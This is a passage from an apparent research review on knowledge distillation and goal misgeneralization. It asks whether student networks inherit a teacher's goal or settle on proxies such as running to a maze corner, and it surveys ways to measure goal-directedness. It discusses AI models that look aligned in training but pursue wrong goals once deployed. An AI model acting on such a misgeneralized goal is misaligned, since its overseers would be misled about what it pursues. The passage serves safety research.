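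The student generalized in a way its teachers did not, but its behaviour resembles "move right", the known wrong goal in this game. The 50 levels differed in their backgrounds and obstacles, but Guillet and colleagues kept the coin at the far right in all of them. The student might have gone for the coin if they had moved it.

### Students that relied more on shortcuts

Image and text classifiers face a similar ambiguity when a superficial feature usually accompanies the right answer. For example, in a common test set of bird photographs, water birds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background.

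In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled teachers trained by methods meant to prevent such shortcuts into smaller students. They then measured each network's *spurious gap*, which is how much worse it did on examples where the shortcut fails. The students mostly agreed with their teachers on ordinary examples but often disagreed with them where the shortcut failed, and many had larger spurious gaps than their teachers. Networks of the students' size trained with the same methods but without a teacher also had smaller gaps on average than the distilled students. Sometimes, though, a student gave the right answer where its teacher was wrong.

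Students close to their teachers in size followed them better, and a bigger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students under ordinary training, moving to a larger teacher increased the reported gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Cheng and colleagues also tried three remedies. With plain distillation, the spurious gaps of teachers and students differed by 12.7 points on average. Distilling through a series of gradually smaller students reduced the difference to 9.9 points, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 11.5. Improving the training data, for instance by representing all groups of photographs equally, helped most and reduced it to 8.2. This fits the view that students resolve ambiguity for themselves, because less ambiguous data helped more than starting from the teacher's weights. But the students also trained on debiasing objectives, which Cheng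 and colleagues suspect interfered with imitation. The results may therefore overstate how far a student trained only to imitate would depart from its teacher.

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) tests networks that identify which of 102 online services an encrypted connection belongs to. Abbasi controlled the shortcut exactly by adding an artificial feature that strongly hinted at the service and varying how often the hint was reliable during training. At test time, he compared each network's performance with a correct hint and with a wrong one. The table shows how far the score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a teacher with 2.3 million parameters and students with about 101,000.

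| Share of reliable hints in training | Teacher | Student trained without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

When some hints were unreliable, the small students relied on them about twice as much as the teacher did, and having a teacher made almost no difference to this reliance. Abbasi concludes that a network's size determines how much it relies on the shortcut. If this holds in mazes, a small student trained by a cheese-seeking mouse might run to the corner because that is the easier rule for a small network.

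The last row is closest to a record made only in non-distinguishing levels, because the hint never misled the networks in training. Every network in that row, including the teacher, relied heavily on the hint. The distilled student fell between the teacher and the other student, so imitation may have pulled it partway towards the teacher. These results are averages over only three seeds.

Abbasi also found that students did inherit some traits from their teachers. A teacher that relied on the hint passed some of its over-confidence to a student that never saw the hint. The average gap between that student's confidence and its accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points wider than for a student whose teacher was trained without the shortcut. In another test, he trained students of the same design on two equally accurate teachers. Each student's judgements about which connections looked unfamiliar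 shifted slightly towards its own teacher's.

This shift appeared only when Abbasi raised the *temperature*, a number that divides a network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. At the ordinary temperature, the teachers put nearly all the probability on one answer, and their students showed no preference for their own teacher. If a mouse is almost certain of every move, its student's own biases would likewise have more influence.

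### A behaviour that neither model had

Experiments on large language models provide the most direct evidence that a student can end up worse than its teacher. In *behaviour-compatible training*, researchers pick two patterns of behaviour that agree on one set of prompts and differ on another. They start with a model that follows the first pattern, train it only on prompts where the two agree, and test it on prompts where they differ. This is equivalent to training only on non-distinguishing levels in the maze.

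In one experiment, each prompt contained an instruction to follow a language tag, then an ordinary question. The student, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, both followed the tags before training. The researchers then trained the student on the teacher's answers to prompts that all had an English tag. Afterwards, the student answered in English even when tested on prompts with a Spanish tag.

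The student started with the right behaviour, which was to follow the tag, but switched to always answering in English, even though the training examples fitted both rules. Subliminal learning can't explain the switch, because the teacher followed Spanish tags too. A newly initialised maze student starts without the right behaviour, so it might settle on a proxy even more easily.

Training can also make a model ignore tags by damaging it. The researchers measured how long training took to reduce the original behaviour to 50% on the test prompts, and they counted the change only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A reader objected that training on text the model would not have written often weakens its general ability to follow instructions, and that ignoring the tag might be just one effect of this.

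The researchers then tightened the rule by also requiring a model to keep more than 90% of its performance on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of following instructions. Their main conclusions held. Models trained on their own outputs looked better than before, because that kind of training reduced performance less. Even when 90% of the training examples were unrelated instruction-following tasks, the tag behaviour usually still changed.

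Varying the relevant feature prevented the change, but only if the variation made the proxy fail during training. When the training tags named English, French or German at random, the model still followed a Spanish tag afterwards, presumably because it had needed to read the tag throughout training. When the tags named English, British English or Scottish English, it answered the Spanish prompts in some form of English.

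Other results were harder to predict. When the researchers swapped the two languages and trained the model on Spanish tags, it still followed English ones. A model trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked, but one trained to mention plants stopped mentioning animals. The choice of teacher affected whether and when the change happened. A low learning rate could prevent it even in much longer training runs. The researchers doubt that any short theory covers all these cases.

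One partial explanation is that training tends to favour small weights. Suppose a model's output is bf + c, where f is 1 if a flag is on and 0 if it is off. At first b = 2 and c = 0, so the output is 2 with the flag on and 0 with it off. If the flag is always on in training and the correct output is 2, any weights with b + c = 2 fit the data perfectly. A penalty on b² + c² then moves both weights to 1. The output with the flag on is still 2, but with the flag off it has risen from 0 to 1, so the flag makes half as much difference as before. This doesn't explain why the language models lost the ability to use the tag so much faster than other unused abilities.

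Always answering in English is a habit and hardly counts as a goal. These models had also trained on vast amounts of text before the experiment. But the results show that a student can start with the right behaviour, agree with its teacher on every kind of prompt in the record, and still come to differ from the teacher on other kinds.

### A mixture of possible agents

A student might also fail to settle on one goal. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), a post from an AI safety organisation, conjectures that a distilled model might act as if it drew from a distribution of possible agents. All of these agents would behave like the teacher on the distillation data, but they could behave differently elsewhere. One way to write such a student is

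$$\pi_S(a\mid s)=\sum_g w_g\,\pi_g(a\mid s)$$

where π_g is an agent with goal g and w_g is the weight the student gives it. If a corner-runner and a cheese-seeker would have produced the recorded moves with equal probability, the record gives no reason to change their relative weights. These depend on the student's biases alone.

In a maze, it matters when the student draws an agent. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for the corner-runner and 0.3 for the cheese-seeker, and the student stands in the middle of a corridor, five squares from the corner on its right and five from the cheese on its left. If it draws one agent at the start and keeps to it, it reaches the corner first in 70% of trials. But a student without memory can't keep to an earlier draw. If it draws again at every step, it moves right with probability 0.7 each time, and it reaches the corner before the cheese in

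$$\frac{1}{1+(0.3/0.7)^5}\approx 98.6\%$$

of trials. A student with mixed goals could therefore look almost fully committed to the corner if an experimenter recorded only where it ended up. Its frequent steps back towards the cheese would give it away. A language model can read what it has already written, so it could more easily stay with one agent throughout an answer.

Redwood Research presents the mixture as a speculative hope and describes two ways distillation could reproduce the original model's faults even if the training examples contain no bad behaviour. The exact distribution of the teacher's outputs may contain so much information about the teacher that the student develops a similar internal structure (the inheritance view), or the student's inductive biases may favour the same result again (shared bias). The student might also learn to predict exactly what the teacher would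 do in new situations, in which case no mixture remains.

### Good teachers and bad students

The view's most distinctive prediction concerns the students of a cheese-seeking mouse. If the mouse's record comes only from mazes with cheese in the corner, then when the cheese is elsewhere, its students should run to the empty corner about as often as students of a corner-running mouse, because both groups share the same bias. If nearly all of the cheese-seeking mouse's students go to the cheese instead, something in its record must have led them to it.

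Many people would find the first outcome surprising. In the comments on Redwood Research's blog, one person calls it "pretty unlikely" that distilling an aligned teacher would produce a misaligned student. That may be right for ordinary distillation, where the data are varied enough to include situations in which a good teacher and a bad one act differently. The corner-cheese record contains no such situations, and neither did the prompts with only English tags.

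Where biases are weaker, students of a single teacher should end up with different goals. In the yellow-line maze, students of one gem-preferring teacher should show a spread of preferences similar to that of reward-trained agents with different seeds. If soft labels carry information about the teacher's preference, the students' preferences should cluster more closely around it.

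## What demonstrations reveal about the teacher's goal

The three views differ first on what the student's data contain. The inheritance view is right only if the record of a mouse running to the corner conveys the goal of reaching the corner, even though the same moves also fit the goal of reaching the cheese.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* addresses a version of this problem, using an agent's behaviour to try to infer which reward it is pursuing. An imitator doesn't have to identify a reward explicitly, but it needs some knowledge of the teacher's goal to predict what the teacher would do in a new kind of maze, where the old moves no longer apply.

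### Behaviour that fits several rewards

Many rewards fit any given behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the harmless reasons for this from the harmful one. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, never changes the best behaviour, so an observer can't tell the resulting rewards apart and doesn't need to. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability*. In *experimental unidentifiability*, two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those the observer has seen. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way, when an agent doesn't encounter the situations that distinguish two goals until after training.

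Amin and Singh give an example in a gridworld where an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Either x is the only rewarding square, or another square y may also have a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. Both explanations predict the same moves until the walls change. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

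In general, observing behaviour π_i in environment E_i leaves a set K(E_i, π_i) of rewards for which that behaviour is optimal. Observing several environments leaves only the rewards that belong to every set:

$$K=\bigcap_i K(E_i,\pi_i)$$

Another environment helps only if it removes something from K. A corner maze with new walls may remove "reach the centre", but it can't remove "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner", so both remain in K even after 100,000 such mazes. A few well-chosen environments can remove much more. Amin and Singh prove that if an observer can design any environment, the number of experiments needed to find the reward to a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of states. In their tests on 10×10 grids, the observer could only place walls, and the largest reward was 10. The best method limited to a single maze still misjudged the reward of at least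 one square by more than 5 on average.

### A corridor with five cells

A corridor of five cells shows how much a single trial can reveal. The teacher heads for the right end wherever the cheese is. Two models, "go right" and "go to the cheese", might explain its moves. To allow for mistakes, each model assigns probability 0.95 to a step towards its goal and 0.05 to a step away from it.

With the cheese at the right end, the two models give the same probability to every move in every cell, so even a million trials would not distinguish them. Soft labels would not help either, because two teachers that followed these models exactly would have identical probabilities.

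Now put the cheese at the left end and start the teacher in the middle. It takes two steps right, and the evidence for "go right" over "go to the cheese" is

$$\frac{P(\text{right, right}\mid\text{go right})}{P(\text{right, right}\mid\text{go to the cheese})}=\frac{0.95^2}{0.05^2}=19^2=361$$

An observer who first thought the models equally likely would now give "go right" a probability of 99.7%. A second trial like this would raise the ratio to about 130,000.

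A student network doesn't weigh hypotheses in this way. It adjusts its weights to reduce an average loss, and a revealing trial counts only in proportion to its share of the record. Suppose the teacher steps right with probability 0.95, as its model says, and the student has the wrong goal and gives that step 0.05. The KL divergence for each decision in the revealing levels is then

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}=0.9\ln 19\approx 2.65$$

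in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (Against a teacher that never errs, the wrong goal costs ln 19, or about 2.94.) If these levels supply 1% of all decisions and the student matches the teacher everywhere else, its average loss is only 0.0265. A student with the right goal that is a little too hesitant in the ordinary levels, stepping right with probability 0.88 instead of 0.95, has a slightly higher average loss of about 0.029. Anyone watching the training curve would have no reason to suspect the first student in particular.

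The student can also remove most of this penalty without adopting the teacher's goal. If it assigns equal probability to left and right when the cheese is on the left, the penalty in those cases falls from 2.65 to 0.49 nats per decision.

A student may still learn how the teacher acts on rare levels. The loss is lowest for a student that heads right everywhere, and a large enough network should learn to do so with enough training. But the training pressure toward this behavior is weak, so a small network, or one whose training stops early, may never learn it.

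### What soft labels can give away

Unlike these simplified models, a real teacher may leave traces of its goal in its probabilities even where both goals lead to the same moves. Whether those traces reach the student depends partly on how much information soft labels can carry.

Demonstrations can carry a surprising amount of information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's soft labels, after removing every 3 from the student's data. The student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after the researchers corrected its overall bias against answering "3".

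Any good network might partly learn to recognise a 3 from seeing the other digits. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, ruled this out by having their teacher memorise random points with random labels, so there was no pattern to find. Students then trained on 60% of the points. On the other 40%, students that saw the teacher's soft labels scored about 50%, while students that saw only the class labels scored about 30%, no better than guessing among the three classes. Because the labels were random, the students could only have learned the held-out ones from the teacher.

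Whether a student inherits its teacher's faulty generalization depends heavily on the temperature of the soft labels. Behrens and Zdeborová showed this with teachers trained on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Some teachers had memorised their training sums without finding the general rule. At a temperature of 10, which spreads the probabilities out, students given enough examples reproduced such a teacher completely. They could answer sums that the teacher had memorised, even ones missing from their own training data, and they failed on new sums, as the teacher did. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost bare answers. The students' performance didn't depend on the teacher, and with enough data they found the general rule.

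Larger models also learn from more than the teacher's answers. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a language model student improved about as much when its teacher had solved none of the training problems as when it had solved all of them. The student must have learned mostly from the probabilities the teacher assigned as it worked toward its answers.

However, a student may inherit something other than the teacher's goal. Abbasi's student became over-confident like its teacher, which relied on hints, but this did not change the student's score on the task.

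There is also a limit to what perfect soft labels could reveal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent gives every action some probability, and more to better actions. If an observer knows all these probabilities, the rewards f(s, a) that fit them are exactly those of the form

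$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

where λ is the size of the bonus, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next state, and v assigns any number at all to each state. In the corridor, five cells with two moves each give 10 unknown rewards. The probabilities supply five independent numbers, because the two in each cell must add up to 1, and so five unknowns remain. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can remove this freedom, up to a constant, by watching an agent with the same reward in a sufficiently different environment or with a different discount rate. Soft labels narrow the possibilities further than bare actions do, but moving the cheese is still the surest way to separate the goals.

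### Mistakes, detours and the order of actions

A teacher's mistakes can also depend on its goal. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with various biases and calculated how well an observer could infer their rewards. One of their gridworlds has a large reward on the far side of a hole and a smaller one closer by. A perfect planner always detours to the large reward, so its route is the same whether or not the smaller one has any value. An agent that plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward when it has value, so an observer can infer from its route whether the agent values that reward.

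The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where an observer starts with 1.39 nats of uncertainty about which one the driver is pursuing. Watching a driver that planned seven steps ahead reduced that uncertainty by 0.004 nats, while watching one that planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.696 nats, about half.

The mouse might reveal its goal in a similar way. A cheese-seeking mouse might hesitate when the shrunken image blurs or hides the cheese, but a corner-running mouse would have no reason to. A student that learned to reproduce those hesitations would have to attend to the cheese.

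But Chan and colleagues' observer benefits only because it has a correct model of the agent's bias. When it modelled short-sighted agents as merely noisy, its conclusions were worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. An imitation-trained student starts with no model of its teacher's biases, so it may memorise the hesitations as quirks of certain pictures or learn the wrong reason for them.

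A student that gets the teacher's labels on states it visits itself can also find evidence of the teacher's goal in states off the teacher's usual path. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, though, the sensible way out of a dead end leads to both the cheese and the corner, so only oddities in the teacher's labels could help the student tell which goal the teacher has.

A student can pick up a preference that nobody could have found by watching the teacher act on its own. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a language model teacher that favoured overlong and repetitive answers when scoring a student, although it didn't write such answers itself. The student learned this preference and started producing them. With a different teacher, whose scores favoured short and correct answers, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points.

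In keys and chests, the order of an agent's actions is evidence about its goal, even in ordinary levels. When chests outnumber keys, an agent that values keys and one that values chests will both collect all the keys and open about the same number of chests. But if the agent is holding a key, with a chest two steps to its left and another key six steps to its right, one that wants to open chests, and prefers to do so sooner, will usually go left first, while one that wants keys will go right. A long record contains many choices like this, so a student could learn the goal from levels that the experimenter has labelled as non-distinguishing. Keys and chests is therefore a poor choice when the record is supposed to be ambiguous, but a good way to test whether students use subtle evidence when they have it.

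### A sound teacher with poor students

Even when the teacher's labels contain evidence of how it decides, the student may find an easier rule. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) show this in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*. *Subtask distillation* trains a small student to do part of what a large teacher can do, in this case telling apart five kinds of wading bird. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training photographs, using a different digit for each kind of bird. In the test photographs, the digits were random. The teachers had learned from ordinary photographs and mostly ignored the digits.

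The simplest students learned only to match the teacher's output probabilities. Others also had to match some of its internal activity. The table shows accuracy on the test photographs; guessing would score 20%.

| Student network | Its teacher | Outputs only, no digits in training | Outputs only, digits on every photograph | SubDistill, digits on every photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
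| MobileNetV4 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6% | 91.9% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

When only half of the training photographs had digits, the output-only students scored between 63% and 84%. To see what the students relied on, the researchers altered one patch of each photograph at a time. When every training photograph had a digit, the output-only students relied mainly on the patch with the digit.

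These students learned the shortcut even though their soft labels came from a teacher that relied on the birds, much as a student might learn to run to the corner by imitating a cheese-seeking mouse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the leakage that Behrens and Zdeborová found, because their random data offered no shortcut and their students were as large as the teacher. When every picture contains an easy shortcut, a small student can fit the labels fairly well without learning the other information in them. If anything, the table makes the students look better than they should, because the researchers tuned each method on photographs with random digits. Someone who only had mazes with the cheese in the corner would have no comparable data for tuning.

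SubDistill, the most robust method, finds the part of the teacher's internal activity that matters most for the five birds and trains the student to reproduce it. Three other methods that matched internal activity less selectively did little or no better than output-only training for the two larger teachers. Training on the relevant internal activity can therefore make up for much of what the data don't determine. But a student trained this way is no longer learning from behaviour alone. If the teacher were a mouse that runs to the corner, the same method might pass on its wrong goal more reliably.

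### When students pick up a teacher's errors

Much of the recent work on inherited faults in language models concerns on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on its own answers. The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice. *Forward* KL, used in the soft-label formula, averages the mismatch over the teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes the student for leaving out something the teacher often does. *Reverse* KL averages over the student's own probabilities, so it mainly penalizes the student for doing things the teacher wouldn't.

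In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the KL direction and the source of the answers separately and found that the direction had the clearer effect on a student's performance. Students trained on their own states with reverse KL also picked up less of the teacher's incidental style.

The same seems to hold for errors. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end eight-item lists after the seventh item. The teachers made this mistake in about 20% of their answers, and the students almost never made it before distillation. After 42 training steps on the students' own answers, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the models, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

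The likely reason is a factor in the update. Let p be the student's probability of making the error at the critical point and q the teacher's. For a choice between two options, the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), change at the rates

$$\text{forward: } 2\eta\,(q-p)\qquad\text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

where η is the learning rate. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward rate is about 0.4η and the reverse rate about 0.008η. A student that hardly ever considers the error gets almost no push towards it under reverse KL, although both losses are lowest when it matches the teacher. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the reverse update at the critical point alone, to the size it would have had under forward KL. The students then picked up the error. The formula doesn't predict the speed of learning in real networks, however,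 and they use it only to explain the direction of the difference.

Reverse KL delays errors more than it prevents them. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps, three of eight students in one model family acquired the mistake at the teacher's rate. Students that already made the mistake in 0.1% to 0.3% of their answers reached that rate within 42 steps. A student could also acquire the mistake through a related habit. One student often wrote past the end of the list, and as it learned from the faulty teacher to stop, it also began to stop too early. A teacher without the fault corrected the same habit without causing the student to stop early.

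The order of training may therefore matter for the student in the corridor. A fresh student gives each direction a probability of about one half, so it doesn't learn the teacher's moves slowly under either kind of KL. But suppose it first trains with the cheese always on the right and learns to follow the cheese with great confidence. When the cheese then appears on the left, the student gives a step to the right a probability of perhaps 0.001, while its teacher gives 0.95. By the formula, reverse KL corrects the student about a hundred times more slowly than forward KL, so revealing levels would help more at the start of such training than at the end.

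Ending a list early is a single wrong decision that shows plainly in the teacher's labels whenever the student reaches the seventh item, whereas a preference for the corner doesn't show plainly in mazes where the cheese is in the corner. The experiments therefore measure how quickly a student picks up a visible fault, but the inheritance view requires students to pick up a hidden one.

An experimenter can reveal the hidden fault without moving the cheese. In *When Teachers Mislead*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a language model teacher's labels reflect its general habits rather than the question. They removed the question, kept the student's partial answer, and checked whether the mismatch between teacher and student changed. Where the mismatch was large and hardly changed, they dropped the label from training. This raised students' average scores from 50.5 to 54.0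 on tests of understanding images and from 60.4 to 63.5 on tests of reasoning about them. That suggests some of the dropped labels were harmful, though it doesn't show directly which habits the students would have picked up.

The equivalent test for the mouse is to erase the cheese from the picture and compute the teacher's probabilities again. They should change noticeably if the mouse seeks cheese but hardly at all if it runs to the corner, although either kind of mouse may behave oddly because it never saw a maze without cheese in training. Adding the altered pictures and the teacher's new probabilities to the record would give the student examples that "go to the cheese" can't explain.

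## How to tell a goal from a copied routine

Even if the record contains evidence of the teacher's goal, a student trained on it may only have learned to act like its teacher on familiar levels. A low return on test levels can't show whether the student learned the goal, because a student that runs competently to the empty corner earns no more than one that gets stuck. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that has a goal may still fail consistently because it lacks ability.

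A useful measure also has to account for a student that reaches the corner only because it always keeps a wall on its right. This student doesn't use the location of the corner or the cheese, but it can still reach the corner because Langosco and colleagues built their corner mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. All the walls in such a maze are connected, so following them leads past every square. If the maze has 64 open squares, there are 63 links between neighbouring squares, and a full circuit crosses each link twice, which takes 126 steps. With a limit of 200 steps, the student always reaches the corner unless it reaches the cheese first.

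### Sorting trials by outcome

The simplest measure is to put the cheese away from the corner and record whether the student reaches the cheese first, the corner first, or neither. Langosco and colleagues sorted their CoinRun trials similarly. They counted an agent as incapable if it died or got stuck, and as misgeneralizing if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. However, they measured incapability on levels like those in training and misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. A student can be competent on ordinary levels and still get lost when the target moves, so it is better to count all three outcomes on the same test levels.

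The rates mean little without a baseline for a policy that can't see the target. The invisible coin provided one for CoinRun. Erasing the cheese from the maze would do the same for the mouse, but a student that has never seen a maze without cheese may behave oddly. It is safer to leave the cheese visible at one square, A, and measure how often the student's route crosses another square, B, then move the cheese to B and measure again. If the student crosses B in 28% of mazes when the cheese is at A and in 30% when it is at B, the cheese hardly attracts it. With 500 mazes, each rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

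This comparison would show that the wall-hugger ignores the cheese. But in a loop-free maze, sorting by outcome would never put it in the "neither" group, and its many arrivals at the corner would look like pursuit of the teacher's goal. The corner therefore needs a baseline too, such as how often the student visits the other corners on the way. Route length also helps, because a corner-runner takes nearly the shortest route, while the wall-hugger goes into every dead end that opens on its right.

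### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a formal test that uses the whole route. It compares two explanations of a series of moves. An *agent* chooses moves that bring it closer to some goal, whereas a *device* responds directly to what is in front of it. Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. For a trajectory τ, meaning the states and moves of one trial, they define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

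$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over possible devices d. Each η is a prior, the weight an observer gives to a goal or device before seeing any moves. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, the probability that the trajectory came from an agent is p_agt/(p_agt + p_dev). A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low but p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its test trajectories. The terms of the first sum also show which goal fits best.

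To check the definition, they generated trajectories by rule in a 20×20 gridworld, without training any networks. The candidate goals were each accessible square, plus the target wherever it was. The agent model allowed for occasional mistakes. The devices could respond only to their last move and the type of square ahead. Lower numbers in the table's middle columns mean better predictions.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
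|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the usual target | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing: target moved, shortest route to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random moves from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest route to the moved target | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the misgeneralizing policy from the capability failure, but this capability failure is an easy case. The policy moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to meet its memorized route, which it then follows. Guessing among four moves for 50 steps would score 50 ln 4, or about 69, so the device mixture predicts this trajectory no better than guessing. Orseau and colleagues similarly found that the test gave a probability of 0.92 for a device on 100 random moves, although both mixtures predicted the moves slightly worse than guessing. An experimenter should therefore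 check that some device predicts a student's moves well before concluding that the student follows a routine.

Orseau and colleagues also tested a trajectory that moved along walls, turning whenever it faced one. The device mixture scored 20.09 and the agent mixture 45.55 (lower is better), so the test classified the trajectory as a device with near certainty. The only candidate goals in that test were four coloured balloons. The wall-hugger is harder to classify because the corner it reaches is also a candidate goal.

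In a 5×5 room with no inner walls, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues can misclassify the wall-hugger as an agent. It starts in the lower left, facing right, with the bottom wall on its right-hand side. It moves four squares right and then four up, which is one of the shortest routes to the upper right corner. If that corner is the only candidate goal, the agent model gives this route a probability of 1/144. Each of the first four moves was one of two equally good options, which gives a factor of 1/16, and averaging over possible error rates gives another factor of 1/9. The device model has to learn three responses (continue right, turn at the wall, continue up), and it gives the route a probability of 1/35 × 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/2,800. The formulas therefore give odds of 19 to 1 that the wall-hugger is an agent.

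Now it starts in the upper left, facing down. It follows the walls down, right and up to the same corner, taking 12 moves though 4 would be enough. The agent model gives this route a probability of about 1 in 2.5 million and the device model gives it 1 in 224,000, so the odds are now 11 to 1 in favor of a device.

The result also depends on the priors. If all 25 squares of the room are candidate goals, the odds for the first route fall from 19:1 to roughly even. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

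The choice of devices matters just as much. In a maze with corridors, the wall-hugger turns into openings on its right, but a device whose only input is the cell ahead can't detect them. The comparison might then favor the agent model only because no device on the list could describe the routine. An experimenter can give the devices more cells as input, but a device that takes in the entire maze could reproduce any policy.

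The test doesn't depend on whether the student plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead and is easier to describe as trying to win than as a long list of responses. Likewise, if a student had copied so many routines that it reached the corner efficiently from anywhere in any maze, the test would rightly count it as an agent.

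A student with two goals can also look like a device. In one trajectory, the system headed for one balloon and then changed course to another. The device mixture scored 64.5 and an agent mixture with a fixed goal scored 92.1. Lower scores are better, so the system looked more like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change during the trial, the agent mixture's score improved to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues left this option out, so their version of the test could mistake a student with mixed goals for one with none.

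### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a policy's moves by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing. They express the goal as a utility function U. For each level of success an agent could have at this goal, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. In a maze, these policies form a family π_β, where β is 0 for random moves and grows with competence. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness of a policy π is

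$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where |A| is the number of possible moves. In their example, a mouse makes one move from the middle of a row, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69 (ln 2), the maximum for one choice between two moves. A random mouse scores 0.

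The same row can test a policy with two goals. Suppose the corner is always at the right end, and the student pursues the corner with probability 0.7 and the cheese with probability 0.3. It always moves right when the cheese is on the right, and 70% of the time when the cheese is on the left. Overall, it moves towards the corner in 85% of trials and towards the cheese in 65%, which gives scores of 0.27 for the corner and 0.05 for the cheese.

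If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score among the candidate utility functions. With only these two candidates, that score is 0.27, which doesn't show that the student has a second goal. If the candidates include weighted combinations of the two, the score can approach 0.39, the maximum for any prediction of this student. A clear gap between the scores of the best single goal and the best combination is therefore a sign of mixed goals.

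The choice of test mazes affects the score too. A policy that consistently avoids something scores as high as one that consistently seeks it. If the cheese is always on the left, a student that always runs right scores 0.69 for the corner and also 0.69 for the cheese. It scores 0.69 for both when the cheese is always on the right as well. Only when the cheese is on each side half the time do the scores separate, to 0.69 for the corner and 0 for the cheese. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score.)

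Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a policy has that goal than success at a hard one. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four in a small gridworld with a cliff, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The score fell because more policies do well when the target is large. Similarly, success at "move right" in CoinRun is weaker evidence of a goal than success at reaching one particular square.

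This measure can also be misleading about the wall-hugger because it includes only moves in states that the policy visits. A wall-hugger that starts in the lower left of the 5×5 room gets the same score for the corner goal as a corner-runner that takes the same route. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. Averaging over many starting squares would help with the wall-hugger.

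The result also depends on which goals the experimenter allows. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy counts as maximally goal-directed, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. The experimenter should therefore choose a short list of candidate outcomes, such as reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, before anyone looks at the student's routes.

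### Coherence of choices

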